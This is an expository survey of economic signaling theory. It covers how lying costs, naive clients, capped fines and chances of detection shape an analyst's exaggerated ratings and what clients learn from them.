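- Higher types never make lower claims.
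- The client never buys less after a higher claim.
- When the client sees an unexpected claim, he applies the D1 test, but considers only purchases that would satisfy the previous requirement.

In the main example, no analyst gives a rating of 0.95. A rating of 0.90 leads to a purchase of 0.66 and a rating of 1 to a purchase of 0.83, so the client's response to 0.95 must lie between the two. The cutoff type would gain from a rating of 0.95 if the client bought more than about 0.72. Type 0.70 would need more than 0.75, and type 0.90 more than 0.82. Type 0.60 would not gain from any purchase, because the lying cost alone would exceed her equilibrium loss. Since the cutoff type would gain at the lowest purchase, the client attributes the rating to her and buys 0.66, which is too little for any type to gain.

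The test also determines where the separating curve starts. The second requirement rules out the strange reactions to low forecasts that let even type 0 exaggerate in the share-price example. If type 0 separates, the client buys 0, and a lower claim can't make him buy less or more, so she saves money by telling the truth.

Kartik proves that at least one equilibrium passes the test, and that every equilibrium that passes has the form described here, except possibly for what the cutoff type does. When b is at least 1/4, all equilibria of this form have the same cutoff. For smaller biases, he proves this only for equilibria with a single pool.

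The selection is only as convincing as its requirements. We can reasonably expect higher types to make higher claims, because high claims cost them less. If they do, the client's purchases also rise with the claims he expects to see. But the test extends this pattern to claims he never sees, where nothing in his experience supports it. A client who found a rating of 0.99 more suspicious than one of 0.90 would violate the second requirement without making any mistake he could discover.

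In *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, Kartik (2005) shows how much these requirements can matter. The sender in his model can also waste money to make a point, at a cost that doesn't depend on what she knows. The ordinary D1 test rules out very little in this setting, while monotonic D1 rules out much more. Kartik calls the stronger test "quite strong" here and advises caution in using it to choose among cheap talk equilibria. With cheap talk alone, neither test rules out any equilibrium outcome, because both restrict only the client's response to unused messages, and any cheap talk outcome can occur in an equilibrium that uses every message.

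There is more reason to trust the selection in the lying-cost model, because the same claim carries different lying costs for different types. A claim of 0.95 is a smaller lie for type 0.90 than for type 0.60, so even an unexpected claim gives the client some reason to think one type more likely than another to have made it.

### When the scale has room above the best type

Full separation fails because the best type's truthful claim is already the highest on the scale. A scale that extends further can make full separation possible. Suppose the analyst can give ratings up to 1.5, although no share is better than 1, and her lying costs are unchanged. With b = 0.25 and k = 1, type 1 has to claim about 1.25 to separate from all lower types. This is below 1.5, so every type can separate and the client learns the exact quality.

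The extra room is sufficient only if k is large enough. At k = 0.1, type 1 would have to claim about 2.63, so the highest types would pool at 1.5. Kartik notes that, in general, if the claim with the lowest lying cost for the best type is below the maximum, full separation is possible when k is large, but claims still run out when k is small. In the quadratic example, exaggeration never exceeds b/k, so a scale that extends b/k beyond the best type has enough room. Cho and Sobel give a similar condition, under which every type separates if some signal is costly enough to deter imitation.

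The longer scale helps the client but not every analyst. At k = 1, type 1 now bears a lying cost of about 0.06, but her total loss falls from 0.18 to 0.12 because the client buys 1 from her instead of 0.83. Type 0.70 is no longer pooled with better shares, so her loss rises from 0.10 to 0.12.

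## Naive receivers and who pays for their credulity

Suppose the analyst faces no lying cost, but some of her clients are naive. Because they believe her and she doesn't want them to buy too much, she limits her exaggeration, much as she would if lying were costly. A lying cost would fall on her, but here the naive clients lose money on bad purchases. Laboratory and market evidence suggests that such clients exist.

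### How credulity works like a lying cost

With a chance q of meeting a naive client, the analyst's expected loss is, as before,

(1 − q)(a − t − b)² + q(m − t − b)²,

where a is a strategic client's purchase and m is her claim. Dividing by 1 − q doesn't change which claim is best for her, and it gives

(a − t − b)² + k(m − t − b)², with k = q/(1 − q).

Kartik uses this equivalence to bring naive receivers into his lying-cost model. A 20% chance of a naive client works like a lying cost with k = 0.25, and a 50% chance works like k = 1.

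The only difference is in the second bracket. A lying cost is lowest when the analyst tells the truth. Here, her loss from the naive client is lowest when she claims t + b, because a naive client who reads t + b buys exactly what she wants. Below t + b, a higher claim improves both kinds of client's purchases from her point of view, so she has no reason not to claim more. Above t + b, a higher claim still raises the strategic client's purchase, but it makes the naive client buy more than she wants. She therefore has to exaggerate by more than her bias to reveal the state.

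### One client who may be naive

Suppose the analyst forecasts a company's profit, which can be any number, including a negative one. She has one client and doesn't know whether he is naive. If he knew the profit t, he would buy an amount t, where a negative amount means selling.

The steps are the same as for a lying cost. In a separating equilibrium, the claim function must satisfy

ρ′(t) · q(ρ(t) − t − b) = (1 − q)b.

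The left-hand side, which came from the lying cost before, is now what she loses because a naive client buys even more. There is no lowest type, so the same markup can work for everyone. Setting ρ′(t) = 1 gives the solution in Kartik and colleagues:

ρ(t) = t + b/q.

Their printed example gives the cheapest claim as b, which is a misprint for t + b.

With b = 0.1 and q = 0.2, every forecast is 0.5 too high. A strategic client subtracts 0.5, buys t and loses nothing, while a naive client buys t + 0.5 and loses 0.25. The analyst wanted a purchase of t + 0.1, so for her the strategic client buys 0.1 too little and the naive client 0.4 too much. Her expected loss is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.04, or b²(1/q − 1) in general.

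She can't reduce this loss on her own. If she adds a further x to her forecast, both kinds of client buy x more, and her expected loss becomes 0.04 + x². A negative x, which would be a step towards honesty, hurts her just as much as a positive one.

When the state has a lower limit, as a share price does, low types exaggerate less. In the least-cost equilibrium, type 0 claims b, and the markup rises towards b/q for higher types, along the same kind of curve as before. In the example, it starts at 0.1 and approaches 0.5.

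### A crowd of clients

An analyst who publishes a forecast usually addresses a whole market and cares about total demand. If a share q of her clients is naive, her loss is then

((1 − q)a + qm − t − b)².

Her claim is again t + b/q, but now she gets her ideal outcome. In the example, 80% of clients buy t and 20% buy t + 0.5, so the average purchase is t + 0.1. Kartik and colleagues prove that this holds in every state, however small the naive share. They also show that this is the only smooth separating equilibrium in which claims never fall as the state rises.

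With a single client, the expected purchase is also t + 0.1, but he buys either t or t + 0.5, and her loss of 0.04 is the variance of his purchase. With many clients, the naive clients' excess purchases offset the strategic clients' smaller purchases.

The analyst also exaggerates for different reasons in the two cases. An analyst facing a crowd would add 0.5 even if her strategic clients already knew the profit, because she needs the naive ones to buy that much. An analyst with a single client, who may be naive or strategic, would add only 0.1 if a strategic client already knew the profit. She adds the other 0.4 to try to influence a strategic client, who sees through it.

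Kartik and colleagues describe the receivers as deceived in both cases, the single client and the crowd, although they define deception as exploiting a false belief to one's own advantage. That definition fits the crowd better, because the analyst loses 0.16 when a single naive client is mistaken, compared with 0.01 if he knew the truth.

### Why naive clients lose more when there are fewer of them

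Each naive client loses (b/q)², which grows quickly as the naive share falls. The table uses b = 0.1.

| Naive share | Exaggeration | Loss of each naive client | Average loss over all clients | Analyst's loss with one client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 2.0 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

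Suppose the analyst has many clients and wants to raise their average purchase by 0.1. If only 5% of them respond to her exaggeration, each of those clients has to buy 2 too much. With a single client, she worries less about a naive reader when she is less likely to meet one, so she has to exaggerate further before that worry stops her.

The average loss over all clients, b²/q, also rises as the naive share falls, even though fewer clients are misled. The strategic clients lose nothing in any row of the table.

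### Cautious clients and mistaken analysts

Few people believe an advertisement completely. The partially naive receivers in Kartik and colleagues' model know that senders may mislead them but can't work out by how much, so they discount claims by a fixed rule.

This caution gives them no protection if the analyst knows the rule. Suppose all naive clients in the example subtract 0.3 from every forecast. The analyst then adds 0.8 instead of 0.5, and they still buy t + 0.5. The same holds for any rule under which a high enough forecast can produce any belief. To protect themselves, clients need a firm limit on what they will believe, such as a maximum profit of 10, however high the forecast.

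Kartik and colleagues note that a sender will inflate her report if she merely believes, perhaps wrongly, that her receiver could be naive. If the analyst believes that q = 0.2 when all clients are strategic, and they know she believes it, she still adds 0.5, and they subtract it to learn the exact profit. Her loss is 0.01 rather than the 0.04 she expected, because none of her clients is naive.

### What the top of the scale changes

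Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, study a single receiver who may be naive, where all states are equally likely and lie on a scale with an upper limit. As in models with lying costs, low types reveal themselves and high types pool.

Suppose the analyst rates shares from 0 to 1, with b = 0.1 and q = 0.5. If the true quality is below 0.76, she adds 0.2 to it, and if it is above 0.76, she claims 1. After a rating of 1, a naive client buys 1 and a strategic client buys 0.88. When the true quality is exactly 0.76, she wants the client to buy 0.86. If she claims 0.96, the naive client buys 0.10 too much and the strategic one 0.10 too little. If she claims 1, the naive client buys 0.14 too much and the strategic one 0.02 too much. Her expected loss is 0.01 either way, so she is indifferent between the two claims.

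If the scale runs from 0 to U, the threshold is U − bK, where b is the bias and K depends only on the naive share q. K is 1 if every client is naive, 2.4 at q = 0.5 and about 3.5 at q = 0.3. The threshold falls when the bias grows or the naive share shrinks. A longer scale doesn't change the width of the pooling region, so in the example the share of types that pool falls from 24% on a scale of length 1 to 2.4% on a scale of length 10.

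A longer scale helps strategic clients, because a larger fraction of types reveal themselves. But the top of the scale limits how far the analyst can mislead naive clients, so a longer scale hurts them. In the example, a naive client loses 0.04 if a share's value is below the threshold, but only about 0.02 on average if it is above.

Ottaviani and Squintani assume that naive receivers don't believe ratings above the top of the scale. If a naive client took such a rating, say 1.3, literally, every type of sender could reveal itself.

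The types above the threshold form one pool if q is above 1/4, two if q is between 1/12 and 1/4, and three if q is between 1/24 and 1/12. When there are several pools, the types in each make a slightly different claim very close to the top. Strategic clients can tell these claims apart, but naive clients respond to them almost identically. The formula for the threshold is approximate when there is more than one pool.

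Nobody in the example makes a claim below 0.2 or between 0.96 and 1. The equilibrium requires strategic clients to take the low claims as a sign of the best share and the high ones as a sign of the worst. These beliefs are as hard to defend as the strange reactions that supported a uniform markup on share prices, but the main result doesn't depend on them. In Kartik's corresponding equilibrium, type 0 claims 0.1, type 0.2 already adds 0.195, and the threshold is still 0.76.

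The uniform markup also requires a bias that is small relative to the length of the scale, with a limit that depends on the naive share. At q = 0.5, the bias must be below about 28% of the scale. (Kartik describes the restriction the other way round, as requiring a large conflict of interest.)

Naive clients do not always lose from their credulity. Ottaviani and Squintani show that when the fraction of naive clients is small enough, every division into intervals from the cheap talk benchmark remains an equilibrium. With b = 0.1, for example, the analyst can claim 0.15 for every share below 0.3 and 0.65 for every other share. A strategic client would buy exactly these amounts, so a naive client who takes the rating literally does just as well.

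This equilibrium requires strategic clients to buy slightly less when the analyst claims slightly more. If 10% of clients are naive and the analyst claims 0.20 instead of 0.15, a strategic client must buy slightly less than 0.15, so that the expected purchase stays at 0.15. The analyst gains nothing on average from the higher claim and faces more uncertainty. Clients are unlikely to react like this, but the result shows that naive clients' losses depend on which equilibrium people play.

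### When the bias is too large for credulity to help

A lying cost penalizes every overstatement, however large the bias b. But credulity restrains the analyst only if she can claim more than t + b. On a scale from 0 to 1, no type can do this once b reaches 1, because even type 0 then wants a purchase of at least 1.

Whatever the quality, she then does best with naive clients by claiming 1, because a lower claim would make them buy less when she already wants them to buy more, and no higher claim exists. In the equilibria that Kartik studies, every type therefore claims 1. A naive client buys 1 whatever the quality, with an expected loss of 1/3. A strategic client learns nothing and buys 0.5, with an expected loss of 1/12. With a bias this large, free comments can't help him either.

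Reports can therefore convey different amounts under a naive audience and under a lying cost, even when k = q/(1 − q). At b = 1, reports convey nothing with a naive share of 50%, which corresponds to k = 1. Under a lying cost with k = 1, types below about 0.09 still reveal themselves, because each type's lying cost is lowest at the truth and the scale leaves these types room to exaggerate.

### Senders who always tell the truth

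Some analysts may be honest even when it hurts them. Chen (2011), in *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers*, studies a model in which the sender may be one who always tells the truth and the receiver may be one who always believes the message. In equilibria where higher types never make lower claims, she finds that strategic senders exaggerate, strategic receivers are sceptical, and messages cluster.

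Assuming that some analysts are honest also removes the need to guess how clients would react to unexpected claims. Because an honest analyst might make any claim on the scale, a client can work out what each claim means from how often honest and strategic analysts make it. Kartik regards this as an advantage, but points out that it fixes what the client believes. If strategic analysts avoid a claim, the client has to conclude that anyone who makes it is honest.

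Chen also finds that a strategic receiver may respond to a bolder claim with a more moderate action. For example, suppose half the ratings of 0.9 come from honest analysts and half from analysts exaggerating shares of quality 0.7. A client who reads 0.9 should buy 0.8. But if almost all ratings of 1 come from exaggerators whose shares average 0.75, a client who reads 1 should buy only about 0.75. The monotonic D1 test in the lying-cost model rules out such responses by assumption, so it is harder to justify where some senders are known to be honest.

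In Chen's model, as honest senders and naive receivers both become very rare, the outcome approaches the most informative cheap talk equilibrium, and strategic senders use only the top messages. With cheap talk alone, any set of messages could carry the same information, but even a tiny chance that senders are honest and receivers are naive selects an equilibrium with inflated messages.

The presence of honest senders is not enough to make strategic senders reveal everything. Kartik and colleagues describe a model by Blanes in which the sender may be truthful, every receiver is strategic and the state is normally distributed. In that model, a higher claim makes the sender seem less likely to be truthful, and claims reveal the state only below a certain threshold.

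### Should regulators reduce bias or educate clients?

Regulators can protect naive clients by reducing the analyst's bias, for example with a "Chinese wall" that separates a bank's research from its investment-banking business. Kartik and colleagues point out that regulators have no reason to require such a wall in the cheap talk benchmark, where bias only destroys information and a bank would want to remove it anyway. If some clients are naive, however, the bank can mislead them systematically and may prefer to keep the bias. A mandatory wall would then protect naive clients without affecting strategic ones.

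This argument holds for a crowd but not for a single client. With one client, the analyst's expected loss of b²(1/q − 1) falls as the bias falls, so the bank would still gain from removing the bias. With a crowd, her loss is zero whatever the bias, so the bank has no such reason to remove it. An analyst who publishes to a market has an audience closer to a crowd, which supports the case for regulation.

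When the scale has an upper limit, a smaller bias helps strategic clients as well as naive ones. In the example with q = 0.5, reducing b from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers a naive client's expected loss from 0.035 to 0.009. A strategic client's expected loss falls from about 0.001 to 0.0001, because more types reveal themselves. Ottaviani and Squintani therefore suggest cutting the links between experts and interest groups, for instance by creating independent bodies of experts.

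They warn that educating naive receivers can backfire. Suppose a campaign halves the naive share from 20% to 10% on a scale without limits, with b = 0.1. Each client who learns to discount forecasts avoids a loss of 0.25, but each client who remains naive now loses 1 instead of 0.25. Since the two groups are equally large, the campaign does three times as much harm as good.

Education can harm strategic clients as well. The table compares outcomes at b = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first three rows use the equilibrium in Ottaviani and Squintani, and the last uses the most informative cheap talk equilibrium.

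| Naive share | Types that reveal themselves | Strategic client's expected loss | Naive client's expected loss | Average over all clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | below 0.90 | – | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 50% | below 0.76 | 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| 30% | below 0.65 | 0.004 | 0.087 | 0.029 |
| 0% | none | 0.031 | – | 0.031 |

Each client would rather be strategic, given what everyone else does, but clients as a group do best when all of them are naive. The analyst then adds only 0.1 to each rating where the scale allows it, and that error harms clients less than the imprecision of cheap talk would.

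Ottaviani and Squintani explain this by comparing belief to delegation. A client who believes every rating in effect lets the analyst choose his purchase. Following her ratings but never buying more than 0.9 would reduce his expected loss slightly, from 0.0093 to 0.0087. They do not mention that the advantage of universal credulity disappears when the bias is larger. Once b exceeds about 0.33, a client who believes everything loses more than one who ignores the analyst and buys 0.5.

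Education is also less harmful when very few naive clients are left. If fewer than about 0.9% of clients are naive in this example, every type can claim 1 and use free comments to convey what cheap talk would. Naive clients ignore the comments, buy 1 and lose 1/3 on average. Strategic clients already learn no more than they would from cheap talk, so they lose nothing when the remaining naive clients are educated.

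The case against education assumes that credulity is the only thing restraining the analyst. Suppose she also bears a lying cost of k(m − t)², on a scale without limits. The same calculation as before gives a markup of

b/(q + k).

With b = 0.1, q = 0.2 and k = 0.2, she adds 0.25, and each naive client loses about 0.063. If education halves the naive share, she adds 0.33, and the loss to each remaining naive client rises to about 0.111, but the average loss over all clients falls from 0.0125 to 0.0111.

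In general, the average loss is qb²/(q + k)², which falls as the naive share q falls, once q is below k. Education therefore reduces clients' total losses where penalties or conscience already limit exaggeration more than credulity does. It still leaves the remaining naive clients worse off unless regulators also raise the penalty. In this example, raising k from 0.2 to 0.3 would be just enough to keep the markup at 0.25.

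## Very small, very large and capped penalties, and the option to be vague

A regulator who wants more honest ratings can raise the lying cost, k, or change how the penalty grows with the size of the lie. At moderate values of k, low types reveal themselves and high types all claim 1. This pattern can change considerably when k is very small or very large, or when the penalty takes another form. Unless stated otherwise, all clients are strategic, every quality from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and b = 0.1.

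### When lying costs almost nothing

When k is very low, types have to exaggerate so much to separate that they run out of higher claims almost at once. At k = 0.01, only the lowest 1% of types reveal themselves, and everyone else claims 1. An analyst with a share of quality 0.01 already rates it 0.45. Once k is 0.0075 or less, even the worst share gets a rating of 1.

The client then learns nothing from the ratings, but the analyst can still add a free comment. If she uses one comment for qualities below 0.3 and another for the rest, the client buys 0.15 or 0.65, as in the most informative cheap talk equilibrium. Type 0 has the strongest reason to deviate. She wants a purchase of 0.10, so she loses 0.0025 when the client buys 0.15, plus k for claiming 1. If she admits that the quality is 0, the client buys nothing and she loses 0.01, so she prefers the inflated rating as long as k is at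 most 0.0075. Kartik proves that for almost every bias, some cheap talk equilibrium remains an equilibrium in this form when k is small enough.

*Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik 2004), an earlier working paper, gives the example of a sales agent who has to forecast demand for his manager. Falsifying the formal report takes work, because the agent has to keep all the numbers consistent, but he can add a brief remark without effort, such as that he hopes he hasn't over-forecast as usual. Managers learn from these remarks even when every agent files the same report, so an outsider who sees only the reports might wrongly conclude that managers learn little.

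A low k leads to this outcome only because the scale has a top. Without one, any positive k allows full revelation, as in the share-price example. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) finds something similar when the cost depends on how far a report departs from a private reference point, such as the output of the analyst's own valuation model. The client can't see this reference point, so it adds noise to the reports. But as the cost of a given departure falls towards zero, reports from different states move so far apart that the noise hardly matters, and the client learns almost everything. The analyst's expected total cost does not fall to zero, because she inflates her reports more.

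### Which cheap talk equilibrium survives

The cheap talk benchmark has several equilibria, and even a tiny lying cost eliminates some of them. Suppose everyone claims 1, the comments carry no information, and the client buys 0.5. Type 0 wants a purchase of 0.10, so she loses 0.16 from the purchase alone. If the client knew her type, he would buy nothing and she would lose only 0.01.

When k is small, some type wants to claim 0, whatever the client would buy in response. If he would still buy 0.5, type 0 avoids the lying cost by telling the truth. If he would buy less, she also gets a purchase closer to the one she wants. If he would buy slightly more, type 0 would still claim 0 to avoid the lying cost. If he would buy much more, the highest types would claim 0 to get the larger purchase.

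*Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) turns this observation into a test called "no incentive to separate". An equilibrium passes if the lowest type likes her outcome at least as much as she would if the client knew her type. With b = 0.1, type 0 would lose 0.01 if the client knew her type. The uninformative equilibrium fails because she loses 0.16 in it, and the two-interval equilibrium passes because she loses only 0.0025.

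In the uniform example, the test always selects the most informative equilibrium. Type 0 wants a purchase of b, so she would rather reveal herself if the client buys more than 2b, which happens when the lowest interval is wider than 4b. With N intervals, the lowest has a width of

1/N − 2b(N − 1).

This exceeds 4b exactly when 2N(N + 1)b < 1, which is also the condition for an equilibrium with N + 1 intervals to exist. Type 0 is therefore dissatisfied whenever a finer division is possible. At b = 0.05, for example, she loses 0.0225 with two intervals and 0.0003 with three, compared with 0.0025 if the client knew her type.

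Chen and colleagues prove the same result under the regularity condition that Crawford and Sobel used to compare equilibria. Without that condition, several equilibria may pass, but at least one always does.

The usual reason for choosing the most informative equilibrium is that both sides expect to do best in it before the state is known. The test gives a better reason, since the analyst already knows the state when she writes her rating. For example, type 0.4 wants a purchase of exactly 0.5. She gets this when ratings convey nothing, but the two-interval equilibrium gives her 0.65, so she has no reason to help the client learn more.

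One reason to single out the lowest type is that every analyst would rather have the client know her true type than take her for the lowest. The client therefore has little reason to doubt an analyst who admits to having the worst share. An older test by Joseph Farrell also allows other groups of types to identify themselves, and in the uniform example it rejects every equilibrium whenever there is more than one. In the two-interval equilibrium, for instance, types above 0.63 would gain if they could persuade the client of this, because he would then buy 0.82 instead of 0.65.

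Chen and colleagues also show that the test holds if senders can prove that their type is no higher than it really is. Their example is a committee that wants the public to think it deliberated for longer than it did. The committee can stay behind closed doors after reaching a decision, but announcing the decision proves that it deliberated no longer than that. Although senders want to seem higher than they are, the option to prove this upper limit eliminates every equilibrium that fails the test, because the lowest type would use it to identify herself.

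Their result for vanishing lying costs covers only equilibria in which claims never fall as the state rises and actions never fall as the claim rises. They do not know whether other equilibria could converge to an outcome that fails the test. The result also requires the cost to depend on the truth. Kartik shows that if senders can only waste money, and doing so costs every type the same, all the cheap talk equilibria remain possible as the amount they can waste shrinks to zero. In the uninformative equilibrium nobody wastes anything, so type 0 can't save money by being more modest.

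In *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) reach a single informative equilibrium without any lying cost by requiring both sides to use monotonic strategies and repeatedly eliminating strategies that are never worth using. They also show that players who keep adjusting to each other's behavior end up at the same outcome.

### When lying is very expensive

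A high k brings ratings close to the truth in every equilibrium, including those in which clients react strangely. The client never buys less than 0 or more than 1, so an honest analyst loses at most (1 + b)². No analyst will tell a lie whose penalty is greater than this, so no lie can be larger than (1 + b)/√k.

In the cutoff equilibrium, the lies are much smaller than this limit. With b = 0.1 and k = 10, the limit is 0.35, but types below 0.984 exaggerate by no more than 0.01, and the others claim 1. As the lying cost k rises, the width of the pool at 1 approaches about 1.6b/k.

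If naive clients are the only restraint, ratings don't approach the truth even as the naive share approaches 100%, because each type t still wants to claim t + b.

### Saying nothing, or nothing precise

Analysts can also decline to rate a share. A separate branch of the theory, which began with work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, assumes that senders can withhold information but can't lie. In these *verifiable disclosure* models, the sender reveals everything. If a group of analysts stayed silent, those whose shares were better than the group's average would speak up. The average quality of the remaining shares would then fall, and more analysts would speak up, until only those with the worst shares had no reason to.

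When the bias is large, cheap talk predicts the opposite. If b is 1 or more, every analyst wants the client to think as highly of the share as possible, and cheap talk conveys nothing. Kartik connects the two predictions by letting analysts in the lying-cost model stay silent without penalty. The cutoff equilibrium still holds if the client takes silence to mean the worst quality, because an honest rating also carries no penalty and never leads to a smaller purchase than silence does.

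The table shows what happens between the two extremes when b = 1.

| k | Types that reveal themselves | Rating given by type 0.05 | Client's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 1.00 | 0.083 |
| 1 | below 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.064 |
| 5 | below 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| 50 | below 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.000003 |

As k falls to zero, every analyst claims 1 and the client learns nothing, as in cheap talk. As k grows without limit, every analyst tells the truth and the client learns everything, as in verifiable disclosure. Which theory fits a market better therefore depends partly on how large the penalty for misreporting is there.

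Allowing silence without penalty also brings back an equilibrium that lying costs had eliminated. Suppose every analyst stays silent, and the client buys 0.5 whatever he hears. Since silence carries no larger penalty than the truth, no analyst has a reason to speak. This requires the client to learn nothing from a rating of 0.9, even though that rating carries the smallest penalty for an analyst whose share really is worth 0.9. Kartik notes that the D1 test rules this equilibrium out for any positive k.

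Analysts can also be vague, for example by saying that the quality is between 0.2 and 0.6. Kartik suggests measuring how false such a statement is by the distance from the truth to the nearest point in the range. The statement would then carry no lying cost for type 0.25 but would be a lie of 0.1 for type 0.1. If the client treats a range as a precise rating at its lower end, nobody gains from being vague. Type 0.25 does at least as well by claiming exactly 0.25, which also carries no lying cost and leads to a purchase at least as large. A type below 0.2 does at least as well by claiming exactly 0.2.

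This argument requires a large bias, because otherwise the analyst might not want a larger purchase. It also requires a very suspicious client. Laboratory experiments could test whether real receivers read vague statements so harshly.

### Should the client let the analyst decide?

Instead of reading ratings, the client could let the analyst choose his purchase. She would buy t + b for him, so he would lose b². When b = 0.1, that is a loss of 0.01, compared with about 0.031 even in the most informative cheap talk equilibrium. Wouter Dessein found in 2002 that handing over the decision is better for the receiver than cheap talk when the bias is small. In the uniform example, it is better whenever cheap talk can convey any information, which is when b is below 1/4.

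Lying costs can reverse this result. At k = 0.01, the client's loss from relying on ratings and comments is still about 0.030, so he should hand over the decision. At k = 0.25, types below 0.62 reveal themselves, and his loss falls to about 0.0045, so he should keep the decision.

Kartik proves that communication is better for the receiver whenever k is at least 1/4 and b is below 3/16. When k is at least 1/4, there is an equilibrium with a single pool, which is at most 4b wide. The client's expected loss is therefore at most

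(4b)³/12 = 16b³/3,

and this is less than b² when b is below 3/16. Kartik also proves that if k is high enough, communication is better at every bias, and his numerical results indicate that 1/4 is already high enough.

The comparison is hardest when the bias is small, because the client's loss approaches zero under both arrangements as the bias does. For small biases, his loss under cheap talk is roughly b/3, which is much larger than b². When k is at least 1/4, his loss shrinks at least as fast as b³, so communication is better for him.

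The comparison leaves out the analyst, who would always rather decide herself. At b = 0.1 and k = 0.25, keeping the decision reduces the client's loss by about 0.0055. The analyst then loses about 0.033, more than half of it in lying costs, but would lose nothing if she decided. A firm that bears both losses might therefore delegate even when its manager would learn enough from reports to prefer keeping the decision.

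### Flat fines and caps

A squared penalty rises faster and faster as a lie grows, but many real penalties don't. A law may set a maximum fine, and an analyst can lose her job only once.

Bertomeu reports that Caskey (2026) analyses capped penalties and finds that low types may pool. Under full support, which usually means that every state in the range is possible, reporting also has to be limited to two messages. Bertomeu's summary does not explain the mechanism, but a simple case shows how a cap can stop low types from revealing themselves.

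Suppose b = 1 and every false rating carries a penalty of 0.36, however false it is. In one equilibrium, types below 0.32 lie and everyone else tells the truth. The liars choose ratings above 0.52, which honest analysts with good shares also use. More liars choose ratings near 1 than near 0.52, so the average quality of shares with each of these ratings is the same, and the client buys 0.52 after any of them. The client learns the exact quality only when it is between 0.32 and 0.52.

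Type 0.1 would lose 1.00 if she told the truth and the client believed her. When she lies, the client buys 0.52 and she loses about 0.70, including the fine. Type 0.4 also loses 1.00 when she tells the truth, but she would lose 1.13 if she lied, because the lie would raise the client's purchase by only 0.12.

A squared penalty has the opposite effect because claiming 1 is a much bigger lie for type 0.1 than for type 0.4. With a flat fine, both types face the same penalty for the lie, and the lowest types gain the most from it. The client's expected loss is then 0.081, barely below the 0.083 he would lose without any ratings.

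But if a flat fine is at least 1 in this example, no type gains from lying, so every analyst can tell the truth and the client learns every quality. A squared penalty can't achieve this, because the penalty for a small exaggeration is always close to zero. A cap adds a second weakness, because once a lie is large enough to reach the cap, making it larger doesn't increase the penalty.

### A chance of noticing the lie

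Clients sometimes notice lies themselves, for instance because an analyst seems nervous or contradicts herself. Balbuzanov (2019), in *Lies and consequences*, studies a receiver who notices a false claim with probability p but doesn't learn the truth. The sender bears no other cost for lying.

Suppose b is 0.1 again, every analyst tells the truth, and the client believes any rating that he doesn't know to be false. An honest analyst then loses b². If type t falsely claims m, her expected loss is

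p(Y − t − b)² + (1 − p)(m − t − b)²,

where Y is what the client buys if he notices that the claim m is false.

Her lie is a gamble between purchases of Y and m. It suits the type who wants exactly the average purchase, pY + (1 − p)m, better than anyone else. Her expected loss is the variance of the gamble,

p(1 − p)(Y − m)².

If this is at least b² for every false claim, nobody gains from lying. The client can make lying riskier by reacting in an extreme way, buying nothing when he notices that a high rating is false and buying 1 when he notices that a low rating is false.

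In the example, even a 5% chance that the client notices a lie is enough to make telling the truth better for type 0.47. She wants the client to buy 0.57. If she claims 0.60, she gets almost exactly what she wants 95% of the time, but the other 5% of the time the client notices and buys nothing. Her expected loss is 0.017, compared with 0.01 if she tells the truth.

A false claim of 0.5 limits how large the bias can be. The client's reaction can differ from that claim by at most 0.5, so the variance is at most p(1 − p)/4, which never exceeds 1/16. When p is less than 1, full revelation is therefore impossible if b is above 1/4. At b = 0.1, full revelation is possible for p between about 4% and 98%.

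When detection is almost certain, some analysts can gain by lying in order to be caught. Suppose p = 99% and the client buys 1 when he notices a false rating of 0.15. Type 0.9 wants him to buy 1, so she claims 0.15 and expects him to notice. If he buys nothing instead, type 0 loses nothing by claiming 0.15, because an honest rating of 0 would also lead him to buy nothing, and she gains whenever he fails to notice. At p = 100% he always notices, so she cannot gain, and full revelation is possible again. Balbuzanov shows that if senders can also make vague statements, full revelation is possible whenever p is high enough.

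Like a flat fine, the risk of detection applies in full to even a tiny lie, which is why the analyst can be completely honest here.

Detection makes honesty possible but doesn't guarantee it. Balbuzanov notes that when p is less than 1, interval reporting, as in the cheap talk benchmark, can remain an equilibrium if the client doesn't act on what he notices. In another equilibrium, high types tell the truth and low types pool.

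Honesty also depends on how harshly the client reacts to a lie he detects. If he notices that a rating of 0.60 is false, he knows only that the quality is not 0.60, so he could reasonably buy 0.5. Then an analyst with a share of quality 0.495 could claim 0.60 at p = 5% and lose only about 0.0005, so analysts would no longer report honestly.

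## Penalising false words or false beliefs when language is imperfect

So far a claim has been true only if it matched the state. A regulator often has to check claims against something cruder, such as the figure a prescribed formula produces, and a claim can match the formula and still mislead. The regulator can penalise an analyst for departing from the formula or for leaving her client with a false belief. American law uses both kinds of penalty. In *Truth and Deception*, Bertomeu and Edwige Cheynel point out that the Securities and Exchange Commission can penalise a company for a material misstatement without evidence that any investor relied on it. Courts, in contrast, usually base damages on the losses the statement caused.

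### Lies that fool nobody and truths that mislead

*Communication with endogenous deception costs* (Eilat and Neeman, 2023) quotes Sobel's definitions of lying and deception. A lie is "a statement that the speaker believes is false", while deception is a statement or action that "induces the audience to have incorrect beliefs". We can identify a lie knowing only what the words ordinarily mean and what the speaker believes, but to identify deception we also need to know how the audience interprets the words. Sobel defines damage separately because it depends on the consequences.

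An analyst who inflates her forecast by her usual markup is lying, but she does not deceive clients who subtract that markup. In the share-price example, an analyst who truthfully forecast a price of 0.70 did deceive her clients, because they concluded that the price was 0.32.

A client who is unsure always gives some weight to false possibilities, so "incorrect beliefs" needs a more exact meaning. In Eilat and Neeman's paraphrase of Sobel's formal definition, a message is deceptive if the belief it produces is a mixture of a completely inaccurate belief and the belief that some other message would have produced.

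For example, suppose a share is average. If the analyst writes "hold", the client thinks the share has a 60% chance of being average, 20% of being good and 20% of being bad. If she writes "buy", these chances become 30%, 60% and 10%. The second belief is an equal mixture of the first belief and certainty that the share is good, so "buy" is deceptive.

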